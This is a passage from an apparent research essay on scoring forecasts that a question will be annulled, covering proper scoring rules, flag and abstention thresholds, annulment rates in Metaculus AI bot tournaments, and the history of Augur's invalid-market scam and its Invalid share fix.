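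The weights affect where forecasters spend their time, even though they never affect what an honest forecaster should report. Suppose a day's reading about the budget talks would move a forecaster from 8%, the rough historical share of invalid questions on Metaculus, to a correct 20%. That improves the expected score by 0.0144α. A day spent on the labour market would move the conditional forecast from 15% to a correct 5%, which improves the expected score by 0.008β. With equal weights, the forecaster should read about the budget. The labour market is the better choice only if β is more than 1.8 times α. A model with limited resources for searching and reasoning faces the same choice. The weights can also change who wins a tournament if one entrant is better at spotting invalid questions and another is better at answering valid ones.

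The organiser can't let the weight on the invalidity score depend on how the question comes out, even to make rare invalid questions count more. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) explains that multiplying a strictly proper score by a factor that varies with the outcome makes it improper. (The paper is about forecasters who value a payment less if the outcome that triggers it takes longer to arrive.) If the invalidity score counts five times as much when the question is invalid, a forecaster who believes the chance of invalidity is 20% gets the best expected score by reporting 56%. Showing a model five copies of every invalid question during training has the same effect. A developer who knows the factor can correct for it by dividing the reported odds by five, which turns 56% back into 20%.

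### When a flag pays

A flag is a yes-or-no declaration that the question is invalid. Suppose a flag earns a reward r if the organiser annuls the question and incurs a penalty c if the question was valid. A forecaster who flags doesn't enter a forecast, so they give up s, the forecast score they would expect if the question is valid. If the organiser annuls a question that nobody flagged, the score is zero.

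Flagging then earns vr − (1 − v)c on average, and forecasting earns (1 − v)s. Flagging is better when

v / (1 − v) > (c + s) / r.

The left side is the odds of invalidity, which are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, for the unemployment question. Suppose the reward and the penalty are both 1, and the forecast score is 0.25 minus the Brier score, which gives an s of about 0.20. The odds would then have to exceed 1.2, a probability above 55%, for the forecaster to gain by reporting invalidity. A forecaster who sees a 20% risk of invalidity and one who sees a 50% risk would therefore both enter 5% and not report the risk.

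The organiser could raise the reward to about 4.8, so that a 20% risk would be just enough for the forecaster to flag. But the forecaster would also flag every larger risk, and the organiser couldn't tell 21% from 90%, because a single flag only shows which side of a threshold the forecaster is on.

The other trouble is s. Forecasters expect lower scores on hard questions, so they give up less by flagging them. These are the invalidity probabilities above which flagging pays, with the reward and the penalty both at 1:

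| Score for forecasts on valid questions | Question with a 5% chance of Yes | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | 44% | 23% |
| Negative Brier score | 49% | 43% |
| 0.25 minus the Brier score | 55% | 50% |
| 1 minus the Brier score | 66% | 64% |

If two questions each have a 30% chance of being invalid, a forecaster under the log score should flag the one whose answer is 50/50 and forecast the one whose answer is nearly certain. An organiser who uses flags to measure question quality would wrongly conclude that the 50/50 question had the worse wording.

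This problem is worse when the reward and penalty for flagging are small. Suppose both are 0.2 and forecasts earn the negative Brier score. An honest forecast on a coin toss has an expected score of −0.25, while a false flag scores −0.2, so a model does better by flagging the coin toss even when the question is certain to be valid. A model trained this way could learn to flag any question it finds difficult, and its developer might mistake that for skill at spotting bad questions.

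An easy fix is to let forecasters both flag a question and forecast it. They no longer give up s by flagging, so s drops out of the inequality. Flagging then raises their expected score whenever the odds that the question is invalid exceed c/r, whether the question is easy or hard. With a reward of 1 − t and a penalty of t, the threshold is an invalidity probability of t.

An organiser could offer a series of such flags, with thresholds from 0% to 100%. A forecaster who thinks the question has a 20% chance of being invalid would raise every flag below 20% and none above it. If the forecaster raises every flag up to u, the rewards add up to u − u²/2 when the question is invalid, and the penalties add up to u²/2 when it is valid. Apart from a constant that the forecaster can't affect, the resulting score is minus half the Brier penalty on u. Asking for a probability of invalidity and scoring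 it with the Brier score is therefore equivalent to offering a flag at every threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, mentions the general result that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores like these.

### Chow's threshold

The flag inequality resembles a much older rule for declining to answer. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a recognition system should reject an item instead of classifying it. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, writes the rule for general rewards. The system should answer only if its probability of being right is above

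(reward for abstaining − reward for a wrong answer) / (reward for a right answer − reward for a wrong answer).

With +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives an equivalent threshold as a ratio of penalties. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for a yes-or-no question where the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining, which is to answer Yes when the probability of Yes is above 80%, answer No when it is below 20%, and decline in between.

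Under Chow's rule, a system with a 50% forecast declines the coin toss, even though the toss is certain to be valid. A system with a 5% conditional forecast answers No on the unemployment question, which has a one-in-five chance of never resolving. The rule is working as intended, because Chow's threshold depends on the chance of being wrong and not on whether the question is valid.

The difference in the scoring is that abstention pays the same whatever the truth turns out to be, while the payoff from a flag depends on the resolution. An organiser who gives a flat reward for "invalid or don't know" has removed that difference. On questions that are certain to be valid, a forecaster should then take the flat reward whenever it is higher than s, so the answer "invalid" would mostly indicate difficulty. A developer who wants to know about both needs two separate options with separate payoffs.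 (The developer also needs a model that acts on the payoffs, and Moon found that open models barely respond to a threshold stated in the prompt.)

### Predicting the resolver

The organiser scores forecasts against the resolution, and an ill-posed question can still be resolved Yes or No. The discussion so far has not allowed for this, because it treats "invalid" as a fact about the question rather than about its resolution.

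Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a question is ill-posed, but the resolver is reluctant to annul questions and annuls only 30% of ill-posed ones and 2% of sound ones. Under any strictly proper rule, the forecaster's best report for Invalid is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 2%, or about 27%. Instead entering 90%, their actual belief that the question is ill-posed, would score worse on average.

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a real contract of this kind on Kalshi, a betting exchange. The contract, on the top AI model of the month, paid out on Yes if a particular Claude model was "top-ranked" at 10 a.m. on April 30, 2026. The rule didn't say which ranking to use. Rankings can disagree on any given day, so the answer depended on which one Kalshi picked, and the researchers dropped the market from their experiment. They expect such contracts to disappear as exchanges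 mature. Until then, a forecaster who expects Kalshi to pick a ranking and pay out should put almost nothing on Invalid, even though the question is clearly ill-posed, and would benefit from knowing which ranking Kalshi's staff prefer.

Forecasters also have to predict a resolver's plain mistakes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that a resolver Chainlink Labs built on a single language model was 99.7% accurate on sports questions but only 84–85% accurate on politics and cryptocurrency. If the rulings of a resolver like this were final, a forecaster who was certain that the answer to a political question was Yes, but could not predict which questions the resolver would get wrong, should report about 85%.

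Ravikumar makes the same point about multiple-choice tests. One audit found errors in about 6.5% of the questions on MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge. A model that correctly declines a flawed question scores lower than one that repeats the labeller's mistake, and no choice of rewards changes that until the label is corrected. Ravikumar proposes fixing the labels first. In forecasting, people could similarly review resolved questions a second time, checking only whether the wording was sound. That would help, but the reviewers are resolvers too, and a model trained on their verdicts would learn to predict those verdicts.

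Rewarding correct predictions of invalidity also gives forecasters a new reason to influence the resolver. Under the three-outcome log rule, a forecaster who enters nearly 100% Invalid and then persuades the organiser to annul the question gets an almost perfect score. As with ordinary forecasts, the organiser can fix this by adding a constant to scores on valid questions. If the organiser adds 1 to the answer score on every valid question in the two-part rule with Brier scores, a forecaster can no longer do better by getting a question annulled than by correctly predicting that it will be valid. However, the forecaster then again has a reason to oppose deserved annulments.

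### Learning from rare events

A strictly proper rule gives honest forecasts the best expected score, but it doesn't guarantee that the advantage will show up quickly. Suppose half of all questions have a 4% chance of being invalid and the other half have a 12% chance. One forecaster can tell them apart and enters the correct probability for each, while another always enters 8%. The first is more useful to anyone who has to repair bad questions, but their average Brier penalty is only 0.0016 lower per question, and luck on a single question typically shifts the difference by many times that amount. The better forecaster needs about 720 questions, of which around 58 will be invalid, before the expected lead is twice its standard error.

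Training a model on the invalidity score has the same difficulty. If 8% of questions are invalid, about one in twelve pushes the model's invalidity probability up sharply, and the rest push it down. For a type of question that is invalid 2% of the time, a hundred examples have a 13% chance of including no invalid ones, and a model trained on them could easily learn to predict that this type is never invalid.

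The penalty for that mistake depends on the scoring rule. If the true risk is 2% and the model reports 0.1%, its expected Brier penalty rises by less than 0.0004, which is too small to notice, while its expected log score falls by 0.041. Neyman recommends the log score when the difference between low and extremely low probabilities matters, and here it probably does. But the log score gives a noisier signal, because that model loses 6.9 points on a single invalid question.

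Flags work even less well when invalid questions are rare. Suppose one question in ten has a 53% chance of being invalid and the rest have a 3% chance, for an average of 8%. A model flags 80% of the risky questions but also 20% of the others. Only 18% of the questions it flags are invalid, because safe questions are much more common. With equal rewards and penalties, flagging them loses points even if the model can also give a forecast. A model would therefore flag too much unless it accounted for its own error rate, in which case it would never flag anything. Chow's rule has a similar weakness. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues which found that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off.

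All this favours asking forecasters for the probability that a question is invalid, rather than for a yes-or-no flag. An 18% estimate is too low to justify declaring the question invalid, but it might lead the question's author to spend ten minutes checking the wording.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

The rules above reward a forecaster for predicting that the unemployment figure won't appear, but not for knowing what unemployment was. This leaves open whether an organiser could reward a forecast of unemployment without ever seeing the figure.

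Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that proper scoring still works when there is only a chance that an answer will be checked, so the organiser may not need to check them all. For example, someone who wants honest forecasts of whether ten studies will replicate can promise to replicate one and score that forecast. This works as long as the chance of a check doesn't depend on the answer. That condition fails if an agency shuts down to hide a bad figure.

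If no check is possible, forecasters can only be compared with each other. The simplest scheme pays people for matching each other's answers, but then they report whatever they expect others to say. In Lehmann's example, a person recognises an Iberian lynx in a photo but writes "lynx" because other people are unlikely to recognise the exact species. Other schemes score each person against the group's average or median, which is usually a better estimate than any individual's. This could also help when invalid questions are rare, because every question has a group average even though few are annulled. Lehmann cites a study by Atanasov and colleagues in which such scoring improved forecasts of low-probability events about as much as the Brier score did.

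Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have the most developed proposal. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and enter their own. After each forecast, the market closes with some small probability. The last forecast then takes the place of the answer. Everyone except the last few gets paid for how much they improved on the forecast before theirs, and the last few get a flat fee. If the last forecast is r, a person who moved the market from p to q receives

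r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the log score for a question that resolves at r, minus the previous forecaster's score. A forecaster who moves the market from 50% to 20% earns 0.33 if it closes at 10% and loses 0.22 if it closes back at 50%.

Forecasters may try to mislead whoever comes last. In an example from the paper, a forecaster believes 49% but could pretend to have strong evidence for 99%. The next person, who knows almost nothing, will believe either number. If the score depends only on agreement with that person, an honest report scores −0.693 and the lie scores −0.055. Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by ensuring that enough people with independent evidence come between a forecaster and the final forecast. Their evidence outweighs the lie, so honesty is the best strategy for anyone who expects the others to be honest. Everyone copying the same number is also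 an equilibrium, but almost everyone then gets a score of zero.

The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, start from the same prior beliefs and have evidence that is independent once the true answer is fixed. The paper includes no experiments, and tests of related schemes have had mixed results. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of these schemes and concluded that the evidence is too weak to recommend using them yet, largely because participants don't understand how their pay depends on their answers. In one experiment by Gao and colleagues, people quickly learned to coordinate on false reports and were less truthful than a control group on flat pay. Karger and colleagues had a more encouraging result when they randomly assigned 1,284 people to different incentives. Those rewarded for predicting the forecasts of a skilled team were nearly as accurate as those scored on real outcomes.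 But the participants knew that the team was skilled, so they had good reason to treat its forecasts as a stand-in for the truth.

These assumptions are even less likely to hold for AI forecasters. Copies of one model have much the same evidence and make much the same mistakes, so adding more copies wouldn't reduce the effect of an error the way adding independent people would. The copies could also easily settle on a common answer without communicating.

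Unemployment during a shutdown is at least the right kind of question for a self-resolving market, because there is a true rate and people can have evidence about it. The bet about cultured meat in restaurants is unsuitable because, if the wording doesn't determine an answer, traders can't have independent evidence about it, and the market can only converge on the reading they expect the last trader to prefer. *Evidence Markets* (2026) instead resolves a market from evidence that the traders submit, with a language model as judge. That would give traders a reason to share what they know, but they would again have to predict a resolver's decision.

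## How often forecasting tournaments annul questions

Metaculus has run tournaments for AI forecasters since 2024, and it annuls every question that it can't resolve. The entrants are bots, programs that feed a question and some recent news to a language model and submit the answer. Metaculus' reports on these tournaments show roughly how often questions are annulled, but they can't show whether any bot expected an annulment, because Metaculus never asked the bots about it.

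### What organisers do with a bad question

Metaculus treats resolution criteria somewhat like a legal contract. It resolves a question by the written criteria, even if its author probably meant something else, and ignores any background text that conflicts with them. Administrators can clarify unclear wording while a question is open. But a clarification that changes the meaning is unfair to people who forecast on the old reading, so administrators mostly clarify questions that have just opened, have contradictory criteria, or have a gap they can fill without changing much else. Complaints first made after the question closes need stronger evidence.

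Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council for questions that might be among the most important 1% on the site. The council is one or more named people with the authority to resolve the question. It is meant to avoid ambiguous resolutions, but Gil's objection to arbiters also applies to it.

In competitions with prizes, Metaculus (2025) has the final say on every resolution. It can still correct a resolution after announcing the winners, but the correction generally doesn't change the prizes. An entrant who wants a question annulled to gain prize money therefore has to persuade Metaculus before the announcement.

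Good Judgment Open comes from the team that won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. It averaged each forecaster's Brier score only over the days until the question resolved, whereas Metaculus counts the days after an early Yes as zeros. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) proved in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that this averaging makes the score improper. The first two weeks of a year-long question made up the whole score if the question resolved Yes then, but only a twenty-sixth of it if the question ran the full year.

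Sempere and Lawsen consider an event with a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks and no chance after that. The forecast that maximizes the expected score during those two weeks is 74%. The selective-scoring formula gives the same number when w₁ is 1 and w₀ is 2/52. They also cite a question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. Forecasts on it started suspiciously high, though Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone inflated them on purpose.

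Another result in their paper affects who gains from an annulment. On a site that ranks people by their average Brier score, an annulled question drops out of the average instead of counting as a zero. Someone with an average of 0.16 should skip every question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly, because an honest forecast there has an expected penalty above 0.16. If they have already forecast on such a question, they can expect to gain if the organiser annuls it.

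### Annulments in the AI tournaments

Metaculus annulled 15 of the 424 questions in its bot tournament in the first quarter of 2025, and 30 of 327 in spring 2026. In both seasons it also gave 100 of the questions to a team of ten Pros, human forecasters it selects for their track records. For the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus reports how many questions were not annulled and how many of the Pros' questions were, but not the total number annulled.

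| Season | Questions for bots | Annulled | Annulled among the Pros' 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 424 | 15 (3.5%) | 2 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 348 after annulments | No count | 4 |
| Spring 2026 | 327 | 30 (9.2%) | 1 |

The historical figure of roughly 8% that Bosse and colleagues use for Metaculus as a whole lies between the two percentages.

The 2024 tournaments don't provide an annulment rate. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans*, on the third quarter, covers 255 "weighted questions" and gives no count of annulments. In the fourth quarter, Metaculus put 122 questions to both bots and Pros but compared them over 96 weighted questions. Metaculus gives related questions less weight, so 122 questions can add up to 96 even if every one resolves, and the difference of 26 can't be read as a 21% annulment rate. For its fall 2025 bot tournament, Metaculus published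 a survey of bot makers instead of a comparison with Pros.

The rise in the annulment rate from 3.5% in early 2025 to 9.2% in spring 2026 doesn't necessarily mean that questions got worse. When an agency stops publishing a data series, every question that relies on it is at risk of annulment, so 30 annulments could come from far fewer than 30 separate causes. If each question had failed independently, with the same probability in both seasons, a gap this wide would appear by chance only about once in 800 tries, but shared causes make such a gap more likely. The mix of questions also changed. Numeric questions, which ask for a figure instead of a Yes or No, rose from 21% of the total to 31%.

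The two counts may not measure the same thing. In spring 2026, Metaculus defined scored questions as those that it hadn't annulled and that had no "resolution issues", and it described all 30 of the others as annulled. Its report on early 2025 mentions only annulments. With numbers this small, a looser definition can change the rate a lot. In early 2025, Metaculus annulled 2 Pro questions and dropped another 2 because it had trouble matching them to the bots' versions. Counting all 4 as annulled would double the rate. In the following quarter, it relaunched 8 questions after a bug in the code that many bots used to read multiple-choice answers, and another organiser might have recorded those as annulments.

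A planner could reasonably expect a tournament to annul between 3% and 10% of its questions, but the apparent tripling of the rate is weak evidence of a trend.

Even at these rates, annulments can affect who gets paid. Metaculus ranks the bots by the sum of their Peer scores, so an annulled question counts as zero, the same as an average score. The spring 2026 winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 points a question and finished 149 points ahead of the runner-up. That lead equals about eight questions at its average score, and Metaculus annulled 30. Those questions could easily have changed the order at the top of the tournament, which had $50,000 in prizes.

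### Why the Pros' questions failed less often

In spring 2026, Metaculus annulled only 1 of the 100 questions it gave to both Pros and bots, but 29 of the 227 it gave only to bots (13%). It chose the Pros' questions at random from each week's upcoming bot questions, apart from some constraints to spread out the schedule. If the draw had been completely random, the Pros would have had about a 1 in 6,600 chance of getting at most one of the 30 annulled questions.

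One possible explanation is the time available to fix a flawed question. A bot-only question stayed open for an hour and a half, sometimes in the middle of the night. That left almost no opportunity for anyone to complain about the wording and for an administrator to fix it, which is how Metaculus would like to handle such problems. The Pros had three days with each question and could discuss it in the comments, and the bots forecast on the same question only in the last hour and a half. A Pro who noticed a gap in the criteria on the first day could have had it fixed before any bot saw the question.

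Metaculus doesn't say that this happened. Its staff may have taken more care over questions that ten experts would read, or the scheduling constraints may have favoured safer questions. The earlier seasons provide little evidence either. In the first quarter of 2025, Metaculus annulled 2% of the Pros' questions and 4% of the rest, but that gap is small enough to be luck, and staff had picked the Pros' questions by hand. In the second quarter, when the Pros had two days for each question, Metaculus annulled 4 of their 100 questions.

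Checking this explanation would help show whether rewarding forecasts of invalidity could work at all. If ten careful readers with three days can remove most bad questions, many of the faults are visible in advance, and a forecaster could learn to look for them. If the Pros' questions did better for some other reason, the faults may be mostly surprises, such as an agency that stops publishing. Metaculus could check by recording, for each of the 30 annulled questions, whether the fault was in the text from the start.

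Its general guidance sorts annulments by cause and illustrates the causes with examples, but gives no counts. Anyone who wants to know how often each kind of fault occurs would have to read the individual questions.

### What the bots are asked for

Metaculus runs many of the bots itself to compare language models. In spring 2026 it had 65, all with the same prompt, which has changed little since 2024. For a yes-or-no question, the prompt supplies the title, the background, the resolution criteria, a summary of the news and the date. It then asks the model to write down

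- how much time is left until the outcome is known,
- what the outcome would be if nothing changed,
- a scenario that leads to No,
- a scenario that leads to Yes.

The prompt includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly, followed by an instruction to give a probability from 0 to 100 on the final line. Each bot answers the prompt five times and submits a combined forecast.

The prompt has no step for considering that the question may be invalid, and it doesn't specify whether the model should assume a valid resolution. On the unemployment question, a model might well list the agency's closure as "a scenario that leads to No", since no figure above 6% would appear. It would then forecast as if Metaculus counted invalid questions as No. This mistake matters little here, but it badly distorts the forecast when a question is likely to be invalid. People who forecast on the website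 also can't enter a separate probability that the question is invalid, because a yes-or-no question gives them only one slider.

Outside bot makers write their own prompts and could add a step about invalidity, but they have little reason to, because a cancellation rule doesn't reward anyone for foreseeing an annulment. They have good reason to read the criteria closely on questions that will resolve. When Metaculus asked the makers of the spring 2026 bots what others should learn from their experience, one theme in the answers was that resolution criteria and edge cases cause catastrophic misses. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review of its own analyses and outside research, bot makers repeatedly mention a similar mistake, in which a bot treats an open question as already resolved and submits a forecast close to certainty.

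The submitted numbers therefore don't show whether a bot detected a possible problem with a question. Missing forecasts don't show this either, because bots often skip questions, and Metaculus attributes the gaps to causes such as provider outages and badly formatted replies.

The models' written reasoning is more promising, because it may mention a gap in the criteria even when the forecast is 5%. Researchers could check whether the bots' reasoning mentions problems with the wording more often on the 30 annulled questions from spring 2026 than on the 297 scored ones. Metaculus invites requests for its data, so the comparison looks feasible. Another possible source is *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) from Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. The page gives forecasts from three AI systems with their reasoning, and it keeps annulled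 questions so that the record is complete.

The comparison with the scored questions is essential, because otherwise a model that adds a caveat about unclear wording to every answer would seem to have predicted all 30 annulments. Even caveats that appear only on the annulled questions don't give a probability, since "The criteria may be ambiguous" could mean a 5% risk of annulment or a 60% risk.

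Direct estimates of that risk are very rare, and the companion to Metaculus' Kyiv question covers only one case.

The AI tournaments could quickly produce enough data to distinguish skill at predicting invalidity from luck. According to Metaculus (2026), the main bot tournament now runs three times a year. If each season were the size of spring 2026, the tournament would supply nearly 1,000 questions a year, more than the roughly 720 required in the earlier example. Metaculus would need to add a field for the probability that a question is invalid and score it separately. The bots already submit their forecasts through software, so a second forecast would take little extra work. Metaculus could leave the new score out of the prizes at first, to measure how well the models already predict invalidity before anyone has a financial reason to get questions annulled.

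### Spikes on whole numbers

Bot makers respond to details of the scoring when they can gain from it. Metaculus documented a case in its spring 2026 report, though it involved numeric questions rather than invalid ones.

On a numeric question, a forecaster draws a curve that spreads probability over a range of values, and scores better the higher the curve is at the true value. Metaculus asked how many commercial aircraft Airbus would report delivering in a particular month, and set up the question to accept any value between 0 and 150, including fractions. Because Airbus can only deliver whole aircraft, some bot makers had their bots put all the probability on whole numbers, which produced a spiky curve that Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution".

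Suppose two forecasters both think Airbus is equally likely to report any whole number of aircraft deliveries from 61 to 70. One draws a flat curve ten units wide, with a height of 0.1. The other also puts 10% on each number, but in a spike a fifth of a unit wide and 0.5 high. Whichever of these numbers Airbus reports, the second forecaster's log score is higher by ln 5, or about 1.6, even though both gave that number the same probability.

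Spikes at whole numbers are honest forecasts, because the answer will be a whole number and a proper score rewards forecasters for including that. But everybody knows the answer will be a whole number, and only bots could easily enter the spikes. A bot can submit a curve of any shape through the software interface, while a person has to build one by clicking on a screen. The extra points therefore had nothing to do with skill. When Metaculus finds such a question, it converts the question to a discrete format, in which forecasters give a probability to each whole number and spikes offer no advantage.

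The bots' makers found this trick, so it isn't evidence that language models look for such loopholes by themselves. The trick also required no influence over how the question resolved, whereas a bot maker would need that influence to profit from an annulment.

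## Cases from markets where invalid questions moved money

When invalid questions pay 50/50, spotting the risk of a shutdown barely improves a forecaster's score on the unemployment question, but it can make a trader money. Augur launched a betting market with this rule in 2018, and at least one person wrote flawed questions on purpose to profit from the rule.

### Augur's equal payout

Anyone can create a market on Augur, which runs on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether (ETH). Automatic programs hold the stakes and pay them out. The project's white paper, *Augur* (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2018), describes how holders of a token called Reputation decide the results. They stake tokens on an answer and lose them if the final answer is different.

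One ETH buys a complete set of shares, one for each outcome, and the winning share pays 1 ETH. If the token holders rule the market invalid, every share pays the same amount: half an ETH with two outcomes, or a third with three.

Augur couldn't guarantee everyone a refund in an invalid market because people could trade shares directly with each other, outside its control. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for Augur users, gives an example. Alice pays 100 ETH for 100 Yes shares and 100 No shares, then sells the No shares to Bob for 30 ETH. Bob sells them to Carol for 50 ETH and leaves. A refund would have to return 70 ETH to Alice and 50 ETH to Carol, but Augur holds only 100 ETH and can't take back Bob's profit.

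Suppose the unemployment question had been on this market, and traders who ignored the risk of a shutdown had priced Yes at 5 cents. Under a 50/50 payout, that share is worth 14 cents, so the buyer expects to gain 9 cents. The money comes from whoever paid 95 cents for a No share worth 86. Someone who hid a fault in the question can expect to gain much more, because they can be almost sure of an invalid ruling, which makes the 5-cent share worth close to 50 cents to them.

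This works only while other traders overlook the fault. If everyone saw the 20% risk, Yes would already cost 14 cents. A trap therefore works best when the market looks ordinary and the answer seems obvious.

### The price of ether at the end of March

In March 2019 a Reddit post accused scammers of gaming Augur in this way. The market that drew the most attention asked for the price of ether at the end of that month and offered three outcomes: below $100, between $100 and $1,000, and above $1,000. The description promised the price at the end of March 31 in UTC, but the market expired about six hours before that. (Press reports gave the expiry as 1:59 p.m., 7:59 p.m. and 1:59 a.m., which are probably the same moment in three time zones. The mismatch was easy to miss.)

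According to the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the creator of a market in the suspected scheme includes one outcome that looks nearly certain and at least one that has almost no chance of happening. The creator then trades between their own accounts to make the market look busy, which moves it up the site's rankings. Finally, they offer shares in the likely outcome at a price that looks like a bargain but is above the third of an ETH per share that an invalid ruling would pay.

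Suppose a newcomer accepts such an offer and pays 0.70 ETH for a share in the middle outcome. The seller puts up the other 0.30 ETH and holds the two unlikely outcomes. If the token holders rule the market invalid, the newcomer gets back 0.33 ETH and loses about half the stake. The seller gets 0.67 ETH, more than double what they put in.

Binance counted more than 4,000 ETH of trading in this market, some of which may have been the creator trading with themselves. Binance was writing before the token holders had ruled, and did not assume they would choose Invalid. They could instead have decided that the market plainly meant the middle outcome, if ether stayed in that range at both the official and the intended deadline.

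An Augur market on which party would control the House after the 2018 US midterm elections drew more than $2 million of trading. Its end date came after the vote but before the new House took office. The Democrats won the election, but according to Binance, some traders sold shares in them, hoping that Augur's token holders would rule for the Republicans on that technicality. The token holders took the common-sense reading, and the market eventually resolved for the Democrats. The author of a flawed question therefore wasn't guaranteed a profit, because they still had to predict how the token holders would rule.

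### One person or many?

Joey Krug, an Augur developer who co-wrote the white paper, replied to the accusations within a day. CryptoSlate's *Binance uncovers “design flaw attack” for Augur prediction markets* (2019) quotes his tweet that one person was creating "almost all" of the purposely confusing markets. In BreakerMag's *Core Developer Says Augur’s Working on a Fix for Invalid Market Scam* (2019), Krug attributed the latest market to a known repeat offender who, he said, created many confusing markets, tried to attract traders to one or two of them, and pointed out the confusion afterwards. Krug also disputed the Reddit post's claim that the trick relied on subtle language errors. He estimated, "off the top of my head", that expiry dates accounted for 95% of the misleading markets.

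He told The Next Web, for *Cryptocurrency platform Augur can’t fix ‘invalid market’ scam without huge update* (2019), that this was only the second popular market he had seen with the problem, after the midterm market. The same Ethereum address had created both.

Krug had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and his 95% figure came from memory rather than a count. But Binance's evidence partly supports him, because Binance traced another flawed market, on the price of ether at the end of April, to the same address. It also reported that copycats had begun to appear. By June, Augur (2019) was blaming "one or more bad actors" who had profited at other traders' expense.

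If Krug was right, the case is weak evidence about how many people will exploit a bad payout rule. It is better evidence that one persistent user can be enough to make developers change how a site works, as Augur's did.

Augur's main defence was supposed to be the validity bond, a deposit that a market's creator loses if the market turns out invalid. It started at 0.01 ETH. Each week, Augur was meant to raise the bond if more than 1% of recently settled markets were invalid and lower it if fewer were. Krug said a bug kept it from rising fast enough.

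Even without a bug, the published formula raised the bond slowly. If 10% of markets were invalid, the bond would grow by about 9% a week and take a year to rise from 0.01 ETH to 1 ETH. As Binance pointed out, the bond also didn't depend on how much money was in the market. A creator who had sold 100 of the shares in the example above would gain about 37 ETH from an invalid ruling, however small the bond was.

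The Augur guide argues against letting token holders refuse to reward obvious scams. If holders ruled on whether they thought a market was a scam, scammers would design markets that divided opinion, and honest holders could lose their stakes by guessing wrong about how others would rule. According to the guide, it is more important for traders to be able to predict the rulings than for every ruling to be fair.

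### Invalid as something to buy

Augur couldn't change its payout rule without new contracts, so in June 2019 it added a filter. The filter showed only markets with a standing order that would lose money if the market was ruled invalid, such as an offer to buy Yes at 80 cents. Anyone sure of an invalid ruling would accept that offer at once, because they could put up 20 cents for a No share that would pay 50. If the offer was still there, probably nobody was sure that the market was invalid. This let Augur use prices to detect invalidity before it had an Invalid share, although the filter would also have hidden valid markets that had few traders.

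Version 2 of Augur added an Invalid share. According to Augur's *Trading FAQ*, if a market resolves as invalid, this share pays 1 DAI, a currency pegged to the dollar, and every other share pays nothing. This applies the three-outcome rule to a market. On the unemployment question, Yes should cost 4 cents, No 76 cents and Invalid 20 cents. The old trick now loses money, because a Yes share bought for 5 cents is worth only 4.

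Traders can also use the price of Invalid as a warning. The Block's *Augur v2 introduces new features* (2019) quotes Augur's advice that steady bids above 0.2 for Invalid suggest a risk of more than 20%, and that cautious users should then avoid the market. According to Augur's *Exploring Markets*, the site by default hid markets whose orders signalled a high risk of invalidity. It also offered question templates, which gave authors less freedom but made a valid resolution more likely.

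Authors could still profit from a flawed question by buying Invalid shares while they were cheap. Krug answered that an author who kept bidding for Invalid would trigger the filter and drive away the people they hoped to trade with. That should limit the profit but might not remove it, because an author could accept other people's offers to sell Invalid at 2 cents without posting any bids. Anybody willing to overpay for Invalid could also use the filter to make a rival's sound market look dangerous.

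Augur kept the validity bond in version 2 but switched it to DAI. *Augur* (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2019), the white paper for the new version, contained an outdated passage promising equal payouts for invalid markets. Krug had hoped to release the fix in the summer of 2019, but it came out in July 2020 (The Block, *The new Augur promises to be faster and simpler*, 2020), sixteen months after the Reddit post.

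### What Invalid shares cost

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin wrote one of the few first-hand accounts of trading with Invalid shares. His HackerNoon essay describes betting on Augur that Donald Trump would lose the 2020 US presidential election. He made most of these bets after Trump had lost. More than a month after the vote, shares that paid $1 if Trump lost still cost about 85 cents. Buterin eventually put in $308,249 and made a profit of $56,803.

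The price of Invalid in this market stayed below 2 cents. Buterin took this as evidence that few traders feared an attack on Augur's voting. An attacker could make about fifty times their money by buying Invalid at 2 cents and forcing that ruling, compared with less than seven times by buying Trump shares at 15 cents. Buterin bought some Invalid shares himself as insurance, which is the use Augur intended for them.

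The 2-cent price is harder to read as a probability. A trader who thinks Invalid has no chance can earn 2 cents by selling a share, but has to lock up 98 cents for months to do so. Buterin argues that this cost keeps the prices of hopeless candidates too high, sometimes at 5%, and the same should apply to Invalid. There was also downward pressure on the price, because every complete set includes an Invalid share, and traders who only want to bet on the election have a reason to sell theirs for whatever they can get.

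The market then resolved normally, which was likely at a 2% risk of invalidity, but also at 0.1% or 10%. Testing whether Invalid prices were accurate would require grouping many Augur markets by their Invalid price and counting how many in each group turned out invalid. Buterin's account does show that a large market can have an Invalid share without nervous traders pushing up that share's price.

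### Why Zeitgeist chose fixed payouts

Zeitgeist, another blockchain prediction market, considered an Invalid token but decided against it. In *ZIP-9*, a design note for the platform, Kliemann compares a rollback (a cancellation rule) with a payout vector (a fixed-payout rule).

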